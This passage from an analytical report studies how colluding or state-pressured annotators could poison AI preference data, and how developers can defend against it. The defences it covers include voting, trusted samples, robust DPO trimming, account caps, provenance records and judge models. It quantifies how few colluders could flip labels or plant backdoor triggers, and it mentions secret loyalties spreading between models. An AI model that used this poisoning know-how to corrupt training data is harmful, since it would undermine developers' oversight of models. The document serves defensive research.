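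Some firms depend on Chinese customers far more than others. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from China. Forbes put the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue at 2% for the second quarter of 2026. In December Mercor's chief executive said it was below 1%, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("AI billionaires fall out over Mercor"). He was responding to criticism from the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The share may soon grow, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the firm plans to open an office in Asia and seek more customers there, including Chinese developers.

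A Chinese customer can learn a lot by buying from these firms. ChinaTalk cites reports that Chinese developers buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. An American developer may pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive rights, but the firm's staff still remember what they learned on the project. A customer that provides half of a firm's revenue can also ask for favours without having any legal power over the firm.

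Buying data doesn't give the customer access to the labels that train American models. If anything, Chinese developers are more exposed to corrupted labels, because they train on data from firms under American jurisdiction. A state that sabotaged a standard dataset might also harm its own developers if they had bought it.

The Australian annotation firm Appen has an unusually large business in China. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) report that its China unit brought in $76.2 million of the company's $119.9 million revenue in the first half of 2026. The unit's revenue had grown by 80% in a year, while the rest of the company's had fallen by more than a quarter. In 2025 Appen said it would cut investment in its US government division because of policy uncertainty, according to Motley Fool Australia's *Appen shares sink after 10% drop in revenue for 1H FY25* (2025).

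Appen's staff and data in China are subject to Chinese law, and its Australian headquarters is subject to Australian law. The revenue figures show who pays Appen, but not where its annotators live or which of them work for American developers. To assess the risk, a customer would have to ask whether people in the China unit could open the customer's files.

Critics of American data sales to Chinese AI companies mostly worry that the sales will improve Chinese models. Supporters of restrictions, writing in Lawfare, point out that almost no laws govern how American data providers deal with these companies. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) describes a report by the advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, which wants targeted limits on sales. It notes that Surge AI has worked for the US Air Force and Army while reportedly supplying Tencent. Representative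 Michael McCaul, quoted in King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026), wants firms to choose between working with Chinese military companies and holding US government contracts. That would reduce Chinese customers' leverage over firms that also work for the Pentagon, but it would not prevent anyone from altering labels.

### Should developers exclude whole countries?

The cases described here involve stolen information, information for sale, or fear of a leak. None involves a state ordering an annotation firm to change preference labels. This is only a weak reason to treat label corruption as the less established danger, because stolen data tends to surface when someone tries to sell it, while an attacker who altered labels would have nothing to sell.

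The argument for excluding a country is strongest where the government can issue secret orders that nobody can effectively contest. Vetting can't solve this problem, since an honest manager may have to obey the same order as a dishonest one. Exclusion also has little downside when plenty of people elsewhere can do the work. For example, a developer that needs Python programmers to compare two pieces of code can find them in dozens of countries.

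Excluding a country to reduce foreign influence does far more harm when the work depends on a language, because it can leave so few qualified annotators that a handful could reverse the results. Suppose 40 people are qualified to label 1,000 pairs in some language, and 30 of them live in a country that the developer excludes. The other ten now label 100 pairs each instead of 25. If 73% of the labels favour one position, as in the earlier example of a disputed subject, reversing the majority means switching 231 labels. That would have taken 13 of the original 40 annotators, but it takes only four of the remaining ten.

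The remaining annotators may also have different opinions, because people who have left a country often disagree with those who stayed, especially about its government. If a developer wants annotators to speak for the public, replacing Russians in Russia with Russian speakers in Berlin or Riga changes whose views the data represents. This matters less if the developer wants annotators to apply its own guidelines, but it still loses people who know current slang and local events.

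Nationality is a poor guide to who might be under pressure. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Toronto for 20 years and has no close relatives in China is probably harder to coerce than a Canadian whose business depends on a Chinese customer. The Justice Department's rule partly reflects this, because it covers foreign individuals based on where they mainly live or whom they work for, and citizenship alone isn't enough. But a residence test still misses people abroad whom a government can threaten through family in its country.

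A hostile state can buy annotator accounts registered in other countries, as North Korean workers have done on freelance sites. People have also reportedly got around Outlier's location rules. A country ban therefore stops mainly honest applicants, who register where they live. It might remove a few people under state direction, but the state could replace them by buying more accounts.

Excluding offices makes more sense than excluding individual annotators. If a subcontractor in a rival state labels a tenth of a developer's data, one order to its manager could affect that entire tenth, and the state would find an excluded office much harder to replace than an excluded account. The same applies to anyone who can open the firm's full database or edit finished files, wherever they were born. A developer could refuse to send work to an office in a rival state and still accept individual annotators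 from that country, especially for languages it can't cover otherwise.

Developers in different countries would also draw up different lists. A German company concerned about secret orders has some reason to worry about American annotation firms, given what US courts can demand. It would struggle to replace them, since many of the large firms that supply expert data are American.

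## What limits the damage from annotators nobody catches?

Some coordinated annotators will pass screening and leave too little evidence to be detected. A developer can still limit their influence by making sure honest annotators outvote them and by keeping records that let it undo the damage. Most of these measures work much better if annotators can't choose their own tasks.

### Asking several people

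The simplest protection is to have three annotators judge each pair of answers and keep the majority's choice. If a fraction f of the labels comes from colluders, and the developer draws the three annotators at random, colluders hold at least two of the three votes on

3f²(1 - f) + f³

of the pairs. The table compares this with using one label or five.

| Colluders' share of labels | Pairs they control with one label | With three labels | With five labels |
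| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

These figures overstate the protection because one colluder can decide a pair whenever the two honest annotators disagree. Suppose colluders supply 10% of the labels and always pick the worse answer, while honest annotators make independent mistakes.

| Accuracy of honest annotators | Wrong results with one label, without and with colluders | Wrong results with three labels, without and with colluders |
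| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% and 10% | 0% and 2.8% |
| 95% | 5% and 14.5% | 0.7% and 5.7% |
| 80% | 20% and 28% | 10.4% and 19.1% |

If honest annotators never make mistakes, voting removes almost three quarters of the damage. If they are right 80% of the time, voting still reduces the total error, but colluders add 8.7 percentage points of error with voting, compared with 8 without it. Preference data is closer to the second case. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 73% of the time, the rate expected from two people who are each right about 84% of the time. Repeated labelling therefore protects questions with clear answers much better than questions of taste.

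Collecting three labels per pair also means a fixed budget covers only a third as many pairs. A developer can get the same majority with fewer labels by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree. If the first two agree on 73% of pairs, this takes an average of 2.27 labels per pair.

Voting protects far less if colluders can choose their tasks, because they can place the two votes they need on each pair they want. A group with 5% of the labels could then control 7.5% of the pairs, about ten times as many as under random assignment. In the earlier example of a disputed subject, two accounts could reverse the majority by both labeling the same 231 pairs, which would use 462 of the 3 million labels needed to label a million pairs three times. Colluders can choose tasks this way on a platform where annotators rush to claim new ones.

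The three votes should also come from different firms, so that a single compromised firm never has a majority. That firm can still decide the pairs on which the other two disagree, which would be 32% of all pairs if honest annotators are right 80% of the time.

### When colluders cast half the votes

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested much larger groups of colluders. They took four real crowdsourcing datasets, with 34 to 164 workers each, and added simulated colluders who labelled every item. For each item, all the colluders gave the same randomly chosen answer. The researchers kept adding colluders until half of all labels came from them.

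When accounts shared answers, majority voting became much less accurate on all four datasets. So did the Dawid-Skene method and GLAD, a similar method that also estimates each item's difficulty. Dawid-Skene and GLAD had worked well when simulated spammers answered at random separately, so the sharing caused the problem, not the low accuracy of each account.

Ueda and colleagues then gave less weight to prolific workers. They divided each vote by the estimated probability that the worker would label that item, so a worker who labels everything gets a weight of 1 and one who labels a twentieth of the items gets about 20. This weighting consistently made all three methods more accurate when colluders were present.

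The simulated colluders were easy for this method to counter because they labelled everything. A real group could keep most of its influence by spreading the same labels over many accounts. In simulations without colluders, the weighting improved majority voting when prolific workers were less accurate than others, but made it worse when they were more accurate. Prolific workers were less accurate in two of the four real datasets, and in the other two, accuracy was hardly related to how much a worker labelled. A developer usually can't tell which case applies without already knowing the right answers.

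### Using a small trusted sample

A developer can recover good labels even when most annotators are colluding, if it judges some items itself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves this for a manager who wants to find the best fraction β of a large collection of items. In the simplest version of the theorem, n workers rate n items. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, and the others may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave.

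With 99% probability, the method finds a set of the right size whose average quality is at most ε below that of the truly best items. This requires at least

ratings per worker = c × 1/(βα³ε⁴)

ratings by the manager = c' × log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

where c and c' are constants. Neither number depends on n, so the manager has no more work with a million items than with a thousand.

The method works because reliable workers roughly agree, so they form one large group with similar ratings. If a quarter of the workers are reliable, there can be at most four separate groups of that size. The manager keeps the group whose ratings best match the manager's own. Without the manager's ratings, colluders who outnumber the reliable workers could copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but apply it to different items, and nobody could tell which group was honest.

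Most pairs of workers in a large crowd have rated none of the same items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by assuming that the full table of ratings contains only a few distinct patterns. This partly avoids the overlap problem that makes coordinated annotators hard to detect.

The theorem assumes that workers receive items at random, and that reliable workers make independent mistakes and rank items roughly as the manager would. The manager rates items after everyone else so that colluders can't adapt to those ratings. Preference data could fit this framework if each "item" is the claim that the first of two answers is better, which would make β about one half. But honest annotators who all favour long answers would violate the assumption of independent mistakes.

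The theorem also requires an unrealistic amount of work. If half the workers are reliable, β is 0.5, and ε is 0.1, the formulas give about 740 ratings for the manager and 160,000 for each worker, ignoring constants. A worker who rates 200 items a day would need 800 working days. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the workers' number is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum. So a few hundred trusted judgments may help a lot, but the theorem doesn't give a practical plan for collecting the workers' ratings.

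The guarantee concerns average quality, so it offers little protection against a narrow attack. With ε at 1%, every label on a subject that makes up 0.1% of the dataset could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. A developer worried about such a subject would have to apply the method to that subject alone, using trusted judgments about it. The method also discards any sincere minority of annotators who disagree with the manager.

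*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended the idea to a wide range of learning problems. It showed that even when most of the data is untrustworthy, an algorithm can often produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of them close to the truth. False data can't change the result much unless it looks very different from the honest data, in which case it forms a separate cluster. The number of verified examples needed to choose from the list grows only with the logarithm of its length, so choosing among 16 candidates takes about twice as many examples as choosing among four.

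Verified examples can show which candidate estimate is best, but they don't make it more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the final choice was also rough.

### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Training methods can also limit how much false labels affect a model. Yang, Xu and Lai propose two such methods for DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They assume that an attacker has flipped at most K labels, and that the developer knows K or an upper limit for it but doesn't know which labels are false and has no clean data for comparison.

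As in their earlier analysis of attacks on DPO, the model scores answers by adding up fixed features. Flipping a label then changes that pair's pull on the model by an amount

s = β × (size of the difference between the two answers' features)

where β is DPO's constant. Swapping the winner and the loser doesn't affect s, so the developer can calculate it for every pair before training, whether or not the label is honest. One method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the largest s. The other, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither tries to work out which labels the attacker flipped.

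Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, where s is 1.5 for 100 of them and 0.5 for the rest, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. With ordinary DPO, the attacker can change the average pull on the model by up to 100 × 1.5/1,000 = 0.15. After Trim-K deletes the 100 most influential pairs, the attacker can change it by at most 100 × 0.5/900 = 0.056.

However, deleting pairs changes the training even if every label is honest. In this example, the developer can calculate that this side effect is at most 0.2, which brings the total guarantee to 0.256. That is worse than the 0.15 for doing nothing. It would be worse on any dataset, because the calculated limit on the side effect is always at least as large as the most an attacker could do to ordinary DPO. The real side effect may be much smaller. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods, so the case for trimming depends on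 experiments.

They tested it on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes, with 30% of the labels flipped. The scores below measure how far each model's preferences were from those of a model trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference.

| Attack | No trimming | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips the most influential pairs | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
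| Steers training towards a chosen model | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first attack was ideal for Trim-K because the attacker flipped the same pairs that the method deletes. In the second row, all three methods also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and trimming reduced the remaining damage by only 9%. Ordinary annotators can't choose pairs by their influence, so the first row is probably weak evidence about such annotators.

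The methods performed best against attacks much larger than a few annotators could carry out. On three datasets, the versions with the added penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker could flip 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the side effects of the defence could outweigh the benefit, so using Trim-K against a group with 1% of the labels might do more damage than the group would. The developer also has to guess K, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low, while the method discards more honest labels if it is too high. The main experiments used simple models with fixed features, not full language models.

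Another approach is to detect false labels during training. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) describes earlier methods by Bukharin and colleagues that do this automatically by treating corrupted labels as outliers. But coordinated labels may not look like outliers, especially on a subject where the colluders supply most of the data.

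Other theoretical work estimates how the damage grows with the number of false labels. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a system that learns from one comparison at a time, of which an attacker can flip at most C. Their limit on the total loss is the sum of an ordinary loss from learning, which grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, and a penalty proportional to C. With 1,000 flipped labels, the average penalty per comparison falls by 90% when the number of comparisons rises from 100,000 to a million. But it doesn't fall if colluders keep supplying the same share of labels. In experiments with four kinds of attack, their method lost less than a similar one without its weighting.

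*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can alter any part of a fraction ε of the records. If the honest data covers every relevant situation well, the upper bound on the error is roughly proportional to ε. If coverage is thinner, the bound is proportional to the square root of ε, so cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% halves it instead of reducing it by three quarters. The results are for simplified games between several agents, and two of the three procedures take too much computation to use. Still, the results suggest that honest labels are most valuable on subjects where a developer has few of them.

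### Limiting what one account or firm can touch

A cap on each account's share of the labels limits the damage even if the developer doesn't know who is dishonest. No published study appears to have tested such a cap on real preference data. The closest experiment is probably the weighting by Ueda and colleagues.

In Anthropic's early pool, the 20 most prolific workers each supplied about 4% of the data. A cap of 0.2% per account would have cut each of their shares to a twentieth of that, but the developer would have needed at least 500 accounts. A group that wanted to supply 2% of the labels would then need ten accounts instead of one. The Kenyan team leader who claimed to have 40 accounts could still have supplied 8%, so the developer should also apply the cap to groups of accounts that share devices or payment details.

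A cap on each account's total labels isn't enough to protect a narrow subject. In a dataset of a million pairs, an account limited to 0.2% of them could still label all 1,000 pairs on a disputed subject. The developer would need a separate cap for each sensitive subject. If a language has only ten qualified annotators, no cap can bring everyone's share of its labels below 10%.

Caps on firms are harder to evade, since setting up a fake annotation firm takes much more work than opening an account. They would also limit the damage from a hacker or a manager who edits finished files. A developer should count firms with the same owner as one, because otherwise it could give Outlier and Remotasks a full share each.

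Developers can also stop people from comparing responses to prompts they wrote. This matters most for backdoors, which need a trigger in the prompt and a matching false label. For example, colluders might write 5% of the prompts and supply 5% of the labels in a dataset of 42,500 comparisons, about the size that Rando and Tramèr used.

| Who judges each prompt | Triggered pairs that colluders control |
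| --- | --- |
| Its author | 2,125 |
| One annotator chosen at random | 106 |
| Three annotators chosen at random | 15 |

Honest annotators would judge most of the other prompts with triggers and usually choose the safe answer. Those pairs would teach the model to ignore the trigger. But a prompt's author often knows best which answer was useful, and a stranger has to guess. Nobody seems to have measured how much this lowers quality. The separation also doesn't protect against a contractor who writes ideal answers or rubrics, unless someone else reviews them.

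### Training without one firm's data

If a developer suspects a firm, it can train a second model without that firm's labels and compare the two. Training only the reward model keeps this affordable. The developer would have both reward models score the same set of answers, then look for subjects on which the two sets of scores differ.

Removing any large batch of labels changes the model a little, even if the firm is honest, so the developer should also train several models that each leave out a different random batch of the same size. Suppose the reward model trained on all the data scores one political position higher in 73% of test pairs. If removing random batches gives results between 72% and 74%, but removing the firm's batch gives 66%, the firm's labels probably caused the difference.

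That wouldn't show bad faith, because the firm may have received different instructions or supplied most of the pairs on that subject. The comparison is more informative if several firms have labelled the same pairs, because the developer can then swap one firm's labels for another's without changing the prompts or answers. The comparison will miss a backdoor unless the test prompts happen to contain the trigger, and it will miss much of the effect if two firms follow the same plan and the developer removes only one firm's labels.

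### Tracing a behaviour to its labels

A developer whose finished model behaves badly may not suspect any particular annotator, and would then have to trace the behaviour back to the labels that caused it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend research on this, which they call data attribution, and consider methods for checking training data seriously underdeveloped.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested a partial version of this. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 pairs related to safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and selected 32 features closely connected to safety from a total of 16,384. A pair scored higher if its chosen answer showed the safe features more strongly, and the unsafe ones less strongly, than its rejected answer. Retraining without a small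 number of the lowest-scoring pairs made the reward models better at recognising safe answers.

A developer could check whether the worst-scoring pairs come mainly from one source. If a firm supplied 10% of all pairs but 40% of the worst-scoring ones, its labels would deserve a closer look. Shi and colleagues didn't test this use. Their method also requires the developer to know which kind of behaviour to look for, and the scores come from a reward model trained on the same labels.

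None of this is possible without provenance records, which the developer needs to keep for as long as it trains models on the labels, and preferably for as long as those models remain in use. A stable code for each account is enough to find and remove its labels, and storing codes instead of names reduces the harm to annotators if someone steals the data.

Banerjee and Aarne propose several ways to make such records trustworthy. Developers would store data on systems that don't allow later changes, require more than one person to approve edits, and log every filter or correction. They would also regularly recompute hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for data from outside suppliers, such as Scale AI, and suggest that suppliers could provide records of everyone who handled the data. They acknowledge that many of their security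 measures would slow down developers' work.

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash. If an annotation firm calculates it just before delivery, an insider could already have edited the labels. The protection would be stronger if the annotation software sent each label, or its hash, to the developer as soon as the annotator made the choice.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also recommends tracking all training data in records that nobody can secretly alter. Forethought is mainly concerned about a future attack that gives a highly capable model a secret loyalty, but the same records would help with annotators. It suspects that leading AI companies currently audit their finished models without such tracking. It suggests experiments in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to detect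 the attack, with both improving their methods as they go. Forethought calls the document a rough research note and reports no results.

Filters that remove suspicious data could help more with preference data than with web text, because preference datasets are much smaller. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned pairs to reach training and a filter catches 99% of poisoned pairs, the attacker must submit 25,000. That is 2.5% of a million-pair dataset and far more than most annotators could label. Banerjee and Aarne give a similar example for web text, in which an attacker needs to poison only 0.00029% of the data even when a filter catches 99.9% of the poison.

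It isn't clear that anyone can build such a filter. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model failed to remove the attack's poisoned examples from a dataset even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

### Replacing annotators with a judge model

AI feedback removes some of the risk from outside annotators, since nobody can bribe a model or buy its login. A model is also easier to test. An annotator might see 20 gold questions, but a developer can give a judge model 5,000 at little cost. A hidden fault that made the judge wrong on an extra 2% of questions would produce about 100 extra errors on that test. The developer can also keep an exact copy of the judge and run it again years later to check its choices.

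However, one fault in the judge can affect most of the dataset, such as the 700,000 choices it made in the earlier hypothetical example. Asking the same model three times offers little protection, because it will usually repeat its mistakes. Three models from different developers would be better, but they may share some biases from training on similar text. A developer that uses another company's model as a judge also has to trust that company and everyone who labelled data for it.

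A compromised judge may also affect later models. Banerjee and Aarne warn that models could pass secret loyalties to their successors through the training data they generate. They cite research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. This happens only if both models share a base model, as they might when a developer uses an earlier version of its own model as the judge. A judge that only chooses between two answers probably has less opportunity to pass on traits than a model that writes the text, but the report recommends recording which model generated each example.

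AI feedback does let a developer concentrate its checks on fewer human labels. The judge in the example was trained on 50,000 comparisons. Three people could label each one, producing 150,000 labels, which is fewer than the 200,000 that outside annotators supplied directly for the final dataset. The developer's own staff could recheck the labels on the most sensitive subjects.

A developer could avoid relying completely on either outside annotators or a judge model by having both label the same pairs and sending disagreements to trusted staff. If the judge disagreed with annotators as often as InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with one another, staff would have to review 27% of the 200,000 pairs, or 54,000. Most developers would probably review only a sample, with extra pairs on sensitive subjects. An attacker would then have to corrupt both the annotators and the judge, or hope that staff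 didn't review the pairs that mattered to the attack.
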